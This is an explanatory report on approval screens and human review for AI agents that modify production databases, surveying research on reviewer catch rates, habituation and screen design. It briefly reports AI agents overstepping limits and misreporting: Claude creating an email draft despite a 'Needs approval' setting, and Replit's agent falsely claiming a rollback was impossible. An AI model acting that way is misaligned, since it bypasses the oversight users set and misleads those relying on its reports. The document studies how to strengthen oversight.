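SAMPLE     3 of 19,800, chosen at random
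  id       plan       last login      invoices
  20417    business   14 months ago   11
  31882    trial      yesterday        0
  07730    standard   8 months ago     6

RECOVERY   Restore from backup, about 3 hours, last practised 9 September
           A restore won't bring back subscriptions that the billing
           provider cancels tonight

This will delete 19,800 of 48,000 accounts (41%) and 71,000 invoices.

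[Approve]  [Reject]
```

The reviewer no longer has to work out which rows the predicate selects. A routine cleanup should not remove 19,800 customers, which is 41% of the total and more than sixteen times the number the employee expected.

The sentence above the buttons follows the design that Hossain and colleagues tested. Their screen showed what the action would do and left the reviewer to judge whether it was a violation. A database gate could add a warning such as "far more than expected", but the experiment didn't test whether this would help, because none of its screens included a verdict.

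### What each field exposes

| Field | Mistake it can expose | Where the gate should get it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | A wrong goal, or a deletion that nobody requested | The user's original message |
| Raw call | A wrong operator, table or value | The exact text that the gate will execute |
| Target database | Production instead of staging, or the wrong customer | The connection that the gate will use |
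| Affected rows, as a number and a share | A predicate that is much too broad | A count on the live database |
| Expected number | A predicate that is somewhat too broad or too narrow | The person who made the request |
| Sample rows, before and after | The wrong kind of row, or a wrong new value | Rows selected by the gate |
| Cascades | Losses in tables that the SQL doesn't name | The preview of linked tables |
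| Means of recovery | A change that nobody can undo | Backup records and practice restores |

The screen should quote the user's whole message, because a paraphrase can omit details the reviewer needs. Suppose a user wrote, "Remove the inactive trial accounts before Thursday's newsletter goes out." The mention of the newsletter might make a reviewer suspect that the user only wanted those customers off the mailing list. If the agent shortened the message to "Remove inactive trial accounts", the reviewer wouldn't see that detail.

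Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect in software, using a monitor that tracks an agent's actions and flags violations of the user's restriction. The monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it detected only 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 legitimate cases. The test involved no human reviewers, but a person who doesn't know what the user wanted faces much the same difficulty.

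A reviewer needs to see both the number of rows affected and their share of the table. A count of 19,800 means little to someone who doesn't know the table's size, and 2% sounds small even when it is a million rows out of 50 million.

Showing the expected number of accounts helps the reviewer catch a moderately wrong predicate, because the share of the table it matches can look harmless. If the agent's statement had used AND but set the inactivity period too short, it might have matched 2,100 accounts. That is 4% of the table, which seems reasonable for a cleanup, but it is nearly twice what the employee expected.

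The employee should provide the expected number before anyone sees the count. An agent that had misread the request as "trial or inactive" would also estimate 19,800, so comparing its estimate with the count wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the employee can't estimate the number, a known total such as the 6,000 trial accounts can still set an upper limit.

The gate can also make the mistake easier to see by counting each combination of conditions in the predicate:

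```sql
SELECT plan = 'trial' AS on_trial, inactive, count(*)
FROM accounts
WHERE plan = 'trial' OR inactive
GROUP BY 1, 2;
```

This query produces the three groups on the fuller screen. The groups show the effect of the OR in business terms, so the reviewer can reject the statement as soon as they see 4,800 active trial customers in the list.

**Sample rows.** About 94% of the accounts that the OR statement matches are wrong, so three random rows will almost certainly include a mistake. A sample is much less likely to reveal a mistake when most rows are right. If a statement matches 1,260 accounts and 60 of them shouldn't be deleted, a random sample of ten has only a 39% chance of including one of the 60. The gate can improve the odds by also showing the rows whose loss would do the most harm, such as the accounts with the most recent logins or the highest payments. The sample should include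 columns that the predicate doesn't use, because every matched row satisfies the predicate, including the wrong ones.

For an update, the screen should show old and new values side by side. Suppose an employee asks the agent to put British phone numbers into international format, which means replacing the leading 0 with +44. The agent writes a statement that replaces every 0:

| Before | After | Correct result |
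|---|---|---|
| 02079460142 | +442+447946+44142 | +442079460142 |

The database and row count would both be right and the SQL would look plausible, but one sample row would be enough to reveal the error.

**Cascades.** The 71,000 invoices matter in their own right, but they also suggest that the statement includes paying customers, since customers on a free trial have rarely been billed.

The **means of recovery** field should describe a method the team has tested, how long it takes and what it can't restore. This information must not come from the agent. Replit's agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, and a false claim that one is possible would be worse. A reviewer who reads "backup available" may approve more freely, so the screen should show this only if someone has practised the restore.

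When the gate can't obtain a figure, it should display "unknown", because a reviewer could mistake a blank or a zero for good news. Hossain and colleagues' monitor likewise reports missing evidence as a separate result instead of treating the action as safe.

### A count that looks right

Row counts don't expose every mistake. Suppose the invented company also runs its software for other businesses, each with a separate database. An employee asks the agent to clean up the data of a customer called Alder, but the agent connects to the database of another customer, Alden:

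```
REQUEST    "Remove Alder's inactive trial accounts."
           Expected by the employee: about 1,200
DATABASE   Production, customer: Alden
SQL        DELETE FROM accounts WHERE plan = 'trial' AND inactive;

This will delete 1,190 of 46,500 accounts (2.6%) and 40 invoices.

[Approve]  [Reject]
```

The SQL is correct, the share is small and the count is within 1% of the expected number. These figures could even make the reviewer more confident than a screen with no count would. The only sign of the error is one letter in the customer's name. Sample rows might help if the reviewer knows Alder's customers, but a central administrator probably doesn't.

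The gate should look up the customer's name from the connection it will use. Most reviewers won't recognize a server address such as `db-7f3a.internal`, and the database name may be the same in staging and production. The team therefore needs a list that links each connection to an environment and a customer. Where customers share one table, the gate should also translate a condition such as `tenant_id = 418` into the customer's name.

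The target can also differ from the database the agent appears to be using. MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* warns that an aggregation (a multi-step query) can end with a `$merge` stage that writes to another database, even though the company's agent server labels aggregations as reads. A `$out` stage can overwrite an entire collection. The approval screen should therefore name every place the operation writes to.

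Reviewers may not always catch a mistake even when the target is clearly displayed. In the approval-screen experiment, some violations were visible in the call itself, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient. Participants approved 10 of 40 such requests when shown the log and 7 of 40 when shown the consequence screen.

A program makes this kind of comparison more reliably than a person when it has exact identifiers. If the employee's request comes from a support ticket that already contains Alder's customer ID, the gate can compare that ID with the connection's customer ID and refuse the operation if they differ, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice the difference between Alder and Alden.

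### Why neither the agent's summary nor the raw call is enough

The agent might summarize its SQL as "deleting inactive trial accounts" whether the SQL contained AND or OR, because the summary reflects the request the agent was trying to carry out. A match between the request and the summary is therefore almost no evidence that the SQL is right. If an attacker's text has influenced the agent, it can influence the summary too. Hossain and colleagues excluded the agent's account from the evidence for this reason, and used a separate recorder to capture the calls and their effects.

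AWS sees more value in the agent's reasoning. It warns that showing only the proposed action can turn review into a formality, and recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences where the reviewer can open them. These positions are compatible if the screen labels the reasoning as the agent's and keeps it separate from the measured effects. Reasoning that contains the phrase "accounts that are on trial or inactive" could help a reviewer find the error, but reviewers shouldn't assume the SQL is correct because the reasoning sounds correct.

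A summary based on measurements can also be wrong. In a test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. They warn that a confident but wrong statement of consequences could mislead reviewers, so they let people open the events behind each claim. A database gate can do the same by linking each count to its query and the matching rows.

The raw call has to stay on the screen because the database will execute it. But reviewers have to imagine its effect, and in the experiment, people who saw the exact arguments without the restriction or the history still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. The same call can also have different effects at different times. Grigorev discovered this when `terraform destroy`, meant as a cleanup, destroyed production because the state file had changed.

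### What current products show

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins, looking in part at what approval prompts show. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the material, then one classified the rest while the other checked parts of it. They relied on public documentation for the products, so they may have missed some features.

ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask for permission with almost no context. Claude Code and most of the approval plugins show the raw command by default, which technical users can usually judge but others can't. Gemini CLI and Microsoft's agent framework add an explanation of the risk to some prompts. Cursor's administrator controls and GitHub Copilot's agent mode show a summary first and let the user open the details, which would suit a database screen with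 eight fields.

Some products show the reviewer the actual change. Claude Code displays file edits as a diff, which shows the old and new text, and the coding agent Devin does the same when submitting code. But Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays appear in less common kinds of approval, while the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. For databases, the equivalent of a diff is a sample of rows before and after the change, along with the total number of rows affected.

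MongoDB's agent server provides a direct example of a bulk deletion prompt. Glama's *delete-many* includes a copy of the tool's source code from December 2025. The prompt names the collection and the database, prints the filter and warns that the deletion is permanent. If there is no filter, it states that the operation covers all documents. That is a good warning for the worst accident, but for the invented statement the reviewer would see only this filter:

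```json
{ "$or": [ { "plan": "trial" }, { "inactive": true } ] }
```

The prompt includes no row count, sample or means of recovery, and it doesn't quote the user's request. The server reports the number of deleted documents only after the deletion. It already has the filter, so it could easily count the matching documents before asking for approval.

MongoDB's contributor rules, as copied in Glama's *Project Overview*, require an easily understood message for every tool that needs confirmation. But if a team adds another tool to the confirmation list, the prompt can be much less useful. In a test that Glama reproduces, the server's generic message gives only the tool's name and asks whether to proceed. If `update-many` used that message, the reviewer would not see which collection would change or the new value.

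A warning based on the type of tool can also mislead. The server sends each client a `destructiveHint` label, which the client can use to decide how to present a request. MongoDB marks updates and deletions as destructive, but not tools that create things. One of those tools can add a network rule that exposes the database to every internet address, and a screen that marked only "destructive" calls in red would show this call without a warning. MongoDB describes the labels as advisory and recommends judging a tool by what it changes.

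Tabularis comes closer to the fuller screen. Its approval window shows the planner's estimate beside the full SQL, and for the invented statement that estimate is accurate enough to reveal the problem with the OR. The approval request also includes the connection's name, which can help the reviewer notice a wrong target if the team has chosen clear names. However, the listed contents don't include the user's request, an expected number, sample rows or the cascaded invoices. The reviewer also has to find the row estimate among costs, joins and scan methods.

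General agent services often leave developers to design the approval screen. For example, AWS explains that the confirmation feature in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents, returns the function's name and parameter values to the application. AWS advises against screens that show only this kind of information, so the application has to add the number of affected records, the target and the wording of the user's request.

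Products sometimes don't show an approval screen when the user would expect one. Couchbase attaches confirmation to individual tools, so a confirmation prompt on the document-deletion tool doesn't appear if the agent deletes the same documents through the query tool. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, describes a less predictable case. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". The browser's record of the call contained `approvalRequired: false`, and Claude said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this behaviour off while keeping access to the tool.

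## How well people judge the calls they are shown

A clear approval screen only helps if the reviewer reads and understands it. In a test Anthropic published in August 2026, about one person in seven refused a dangerous command that appeared among ordinary permission prompts.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

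Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the organisers chose when to show it. If they showed it after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start.

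The testers also weren't working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose. Someone who approved a destructive command in a test environment may have read it and reasonably not cared. An administrator responsible for 48,000 real customer accounts has more reason to be careful. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so it's unclear whether the setting made the catch rate too low or too high.

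Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers in its text, but they are "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. People who don't often read shell commands would presumably miss more of the unsafe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the participants refused safe commands. If they refused 10% of those, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean that they could barely tell safe commands from unsafe ones.

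Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. In its post, it announces that most new Claude Code sessions will use an automated check instead of permission prompts, and reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026) accepts the finding about people and considers confirmation fatigue real, but asks for independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. An independent repeat of the human test would be just as useful. Although Anthropic argues against routine prompts, it still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

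If reviewers at the invented company did no better than these testers, an approval gate would make sense for only some of its deletions. Suppose one operation in a hundred is wrong and the other costs are the same as before. With a catch rate of 13.6%, holding an operation for approval is the cheapest choice when a mistake costs between about $5,900 and $33,500. With a catch rate of 5%, that range shrinks to between about $15,900 and $30,400.

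### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. Neither figure is good evidence of how carefully people review prompts.

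As before, p is the share of calls that are wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the false rejection rate. The share of calls that a reviewer rejects is then:

`rejection rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f`

Suppose 3% of calls are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those, accepts everything else and so approves 97%. A reviewer who never catches a mistake but turns away 3.1% of the correct calls also approves 97%. The approval rate limits the possible catch rate only when wrong calls are more common than rejections:

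| Share of calls that are wrong | Catch rates that fit a 97% approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 3% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 6% | At most 50% |
| 10% | At most 30% |

Approving 97% of calls would be alarming if one in ten were wrong, but Anthropic doesn't report how many were. The approval rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because users became less careful, or because the agent became more reliable. The rate can also change when users write rules that let certain shell commands run without asking, because it covers only the calls that still produce a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule.

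Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic contrasts this with the 3% rejection rate for individual prompts and suggests that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, and the 39% does show that users don't approve everything. But a plan covers many steps, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a better one. If 39% of plans needed changes, a perfect reviewer would reject 39% of them. Approving a plan also doesn't mean the SQL will be right. An employee could approve "delete accounts that are both inactive and on trial", and the agent could still write OR instead of AND in the query.

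A call that a reviewer has approved may be only slightly less likely to be wrong than one nobody has reviewed. Suppose one call in a hundred is wrong, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the wrong calls and approves 97% of all calls. Then 0.89% of the approved calls are wrong, compared with 1% before the review, a reduction of about a tenth.

### What developers report about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. They recruited them through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and other doubtful responses. Half of these developers used agents daily, and 38% worked on production systems.

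Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes anyone who gave either answer for any of the seven types.

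Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewing code and approving actions are separate checks, so a team can't assume that its most careful programmers will also be careful when approving actions.

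Developers who inspected diffs reported approving four types of action without close review less often than developers who didn't. These included destructive or privileged commands, and changes to database, infrastructure or production settings. The rank-biserial correlations were between −0.25 and −0.33. This means that if one developer is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who inspects diffs reports less frequent approval without close review is 25 to 33 percentage points higher than the probability that the other does.

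Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, showing rows before and after a change should help a database reviewer. But caution may lead people both to inspect diffs and to read prompts, without one habit causing the other. The researchers leave the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for future studies.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling reviewers about the Replit or PocketOS losses may therefore do little to change how they approve.

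Close reading also doesn't guarantee understanding. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

These answers are self-reports. People forget, and some may overstate how careful they are, so the true shares could be higher. But approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The survey describes habits but can't provide a catch rate, because nobody checked which approvals were mistakes.

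### Reviewers who approve more over time

Records of reviewers' actual behaviour avoid some of these problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub over about seven months of 2025. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code that someone reviews before the project adopts them. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

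The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and didn't change for 20%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

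Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so length didn't make later ones easier to review. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient with everyone, since approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected the code just as thoroughly, so the number of comments would not have fallen. This argument is weak because comments record the problems reviewers raise, not how carefully they read. A reviewer who reads a flawless change line by line will approve it without commenting, so if the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall without any loss of attention.

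The agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality over time. They acknowledge that they can't establish why approval rose, and that the rise would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

The median time between a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the requests mostly spent longer in a queue, so the increase may not mean that reviewers took more care. Reading time is also unknown when an approval gate records only when a request arrives and when someone answers, because a two-hour delay may include only ten seconds of reading.

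### Repetition and trust

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Wu and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study as evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. Approval prompts seem likely to have the same effect, since they look alike and approving one is usually harmless. The lower catch rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test fits this explanation, though tiredness would produce the same pattern.

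Repetition within a session can't explain most of what the testers missed, however. About 83% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session. In a simulation of reviewer capacity, Turan assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which looks far too optimistic.

Another possible reason is over-reliance, which means trusting an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with other tasks. An administrator who answers approval requests between other jobs would be similarly busy.

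*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports over-reliance in three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. In the first, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, although the cart contained only two.

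In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A database reviewer could make the same mistake. An agent can reasonably plan to find the trial accounts, check which are inactive and delete those, but still write OR instead of AND in the last step.

The third study compared the original screen with a new one designed to make checking easier. The new screen listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Each participant judged four results with each screen, and half of the results were wrong. The counts of caught and rejected results below are worked out from the averages in the paper:

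| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with the new screen as with the old one. They caught them faster, but were more confident in their answer when they missed an error. The small improvement in overall accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections. These differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

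The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning could give an unmet requirement a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to people's false confidence. A database gate should therefore not show ticks based on the agent's own claims.

### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

People also miss things because those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become very inaccurate when they search for something rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players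 looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Specialists have the same problem in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test cases, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's breast-screening work over nine months. The cases arrived so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one as a test. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

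The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the later session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session, so those seven were visible to a specialist who was looking for them. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, though this difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since one was real work and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The researchers couldn't raise the share of cancers to 50% in normal work because the radiologists would have noticed at once.

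*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, suggests why rarity matters. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else (their sensitivity) didn't reliably change. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices.

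The same distinction applies to a gate. In the standard model, sensitivity is:

`sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)`

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In their later session, the radiologists caught 88% of cancers with 27% false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.79. A database reviewer with the same sensitivity could catch 88% of wrong operations while rejecting 27% of correct ones. If the reviewer were more tolerant and rejected only 10% of correct operations, they would catch only about 69% of the wrong ones.

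Whether tolerance is a mistake depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose one operation in a hundred is wrong and each false rejection costs $30. If a wrong operation costs $40,000, the suspicious reviewer saves the company about $70 more per operation than the tolerant one. If it costs $500, the tolerant reviewer saves about $4 more, though neither saves enough to cover a $5 review. Evans and colleagues note that being slow to report a very rare event is usually wise, but less so in medical screening. Reviewers may become more tolerant because mistakes are rare, even when those mistakes are very expensive for the company.

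Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every answer whether it was right. They suggest that repeated confirmation that nothing was there reinforces the expectation of finding nothing. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome. Database reviewers are rarely told whether they were right, but they may take a lack of complaints as a sign that an approval was correct.

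Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results, so the true effect may be smaller. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

Inattention may also explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If this is right, even a reviewer willing to reject a statement on slight evidence could miss a mistake in it.

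How rare unsafe requests are might also help explain why catch rates differ so much between tests of approval. In the approval-screen experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, and even people who saw only a short description caught 45% of the unsafe ones. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of these commands. But the two tests also used different people, tasks and screens, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

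### A specialist who sees two requests a week

None of these studies tested a database specialist who reviews two held operations a week, and none measured how well people find errors in SQL that they didn't write. Some of the findings are still more relevant than others to such a specialist.

The decline within a session in Anthropic's test is among the least relevant findings here, because a reviewer who gets two requests a week takes almost six months to see 50. Reviewers may still change gradually at low volume. The GitHub reviewers who became more approving had a median of only 17 reviews each over up to seven months, which is fewer than two a week. It is unknown whether they had become less attentive or the code had improved.

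The rarity of errors is a more serious concern. If one operation in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who gets two requests a week will see about one wrong operation a year. The mammography study is the closest comparison, because it involved specialists doing their normal work with about the same share of positive cases. But a radiologist searches an image for something that may be faint, while a database reviewer reads a short statement and a few numbers. On a well-designed screen, 19,800 deletions where the employee expected 1,200 should be much easier to notice than an early tumour, though a customer name that is wrong by one letter may not be.

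Over-reliance could also be a problem, and a reliable agent may make it worse. After a year of correct deletions, the specialist has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. That expectation is usually right, but it doesn't help them find an incorrect deletion.

The specialist has some advantages over Anthropic's testers. They can read the statement, they know the database, and they will probably have to help repair any damage. A catch rate of 13.6% is therefore probably too low for them, although nobody has shown this. If they matched the radiologists' 70% in the clinic, holding would be the cheapest choice for mistakes costing between about $1,100 and $96,000, a much wider range than at 13.6%.

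The company can't find out which figure is closer by waiting. With one wrong operation a year, it would have about five cases after five years. If the specialist had caught four of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

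## Keeping reviewers attentive and measuring what they catch

A reviewer who sees one real mistake a year gets almost no practice at spotting mistakes, and the company gets almost no evidence of whether the reviewer can spot them. The company can change the reviewer's task to make mistakes easier to notice, and it can put deliberate mistakes in the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches.

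### One approval for a plan or a batch

A gate can make fewer requests by grouping several operations into each one. Wang and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, a research system that bundles related actions into one decision, and ACE, which asks for one decision on an abstract plan. Devin asks once about the plan and again about the finished code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds signs of strain in action-by-action approval and mentions plan review as another form of oversight.

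A plan described in words can be right even when its SQL is wrong, so reviewers should be shown the exact statements in a batch, each with its own preview. Suppose an employee wants to run the same cleanup on 40 customers' databases. With all 40 row counts in one table, a reviewer could easily see that one customer was about to lose 35% of its accounts while the others would lose 2% to 4%. That difference would be hard to notice across 40 separate requests.

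But if all 40 statements contain the same mistaken OR, a reviewer who approves them as a batch has only one chance to notice it. With separate requests and a 13.6% chance of noticing each time, the reviewer would approve the mistake on about six databases on average before stopping the rest. To do as well, a batch reviewer would need to catch the mistake 84% of the time. This comparison overstates the benefit of separate requests, because someone who misreads the OR once will probably misread it again. A sensible compromise is to run an approved batch on one database first and let the employee inspect the result before the other 39 run.

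Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on each action individually. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting or spending, and a third relied on a model's review. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked about 40% of the unwanted activity, compared with about 60% for the group that decided on each action (rates calculated from Yan's counts). The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

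The rules caused little of the damage. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", and people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of fewer prompts, but it does give teams good reason to test a batch screen before relying on it.

### Making the reviewer type something

A gate can also disable the Approve button until the reviewer types information from the screen. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on online workers who thought they were evaluating games. One game's website, secretly run by the researchers, showed a fake Windows dialog asking to install software. In some versions, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft".

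With a plain dialog, 53 of 87 people (61%) installed the suspicious software, compared with 31 of 96 (32%) of those who had to retype the publisher's name. Typing barely reduced installations from the genuine publisher (63% with the plain dialog, 60% with typing), so people weren't just giving up. However, 23 of the 31 who typed the false name and installed the software could later pick that name from a list, so they had read it and still gone ahead.

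Another experiment tested whether retyping text helps people notice a change in a dialog they have dismissed many times. Participants dismissed dialogs for two and a half minutes, during which only "yes" worked. A line in the dialog then told them to press "no" to finish early. Only 14% did so the first time with a plain dialog, and 15% when the line was in yellow on black. The rate was 58% when they had to swipe the mouse across the line, 59% with a moving highlight followed by a short forced delay, and about 74% when they had to retype the line. Participants had nothing at risk, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that people annoyed by the extra work had more reason to look for a way out.

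In a follow-up, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied the amount of repetition and concluded that the two designs that forced people to interact with the text resisted habituation. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the test with the plain and swipe dialogs. These are the shares of people who noticed the new instruction the first time, worked out from the counts that Busse and colleagues list for both studies:

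| Study and dialog | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up, plain | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Follow-up, swipe | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Replication, plain | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Replication, swipe | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swiping helped in both studies at every level of repetition. In the replication, the share of people who noticed fell with repetition for both dialogs, but it stayed more than 20 percentage points higher with swiping. Busse and colleagues didn't repeat the typing test. In a further experiment with 1,236 people, they paid a few cents for each correct answer and cancelled the bonus after a wrong one. This cut the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points, which supports the idea that reviewers take more care when they lose money for mistakes.

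Making the reviewer type `accounts` wouldn't catch the agent's mistaken OR, because the table is right and the reviewer types the same word every time. Typing 19,800 at least forces the reviewer to look at the count. When the agent has picked the wrong customer, copying "Alden" from the screen could fail in the same way as copying "Miicr0s0ft". It would be better to ask the reviewer to enter the customer's name from the original request before the screen shows the target, and have the gate compare the two. A reviewer who types "Alder" then exposes the mistake without having to notice it. The dialog experiments didn't test this variation. Typing also takes time, so it should be required only for the few operations that could cause the largest losses.

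### Adding a second approver

Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong operations, rejects 10% of correct ones, and can stop an operation alone. If their errors are independent, two reviewers catch 84% of wrong operations but also reject 19% of correct ones. The gain is much smaller if both miss the same kind of mistake. For example, if half of all mistakes involve the wrong database and the screen doesn't name it, a reviewer who catches none of those and 80% of the others catches 40% overall. Adding a second such reviewer raises that only to 48%.

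Hospitals have long had two nurses check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the second check was independent.

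Double checks are often not done as intended. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a second check can range from independent verification to a "primed" check, in which nurses confirm the details together, and a completed record doesn't show which kind was done. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven steps in a double check.

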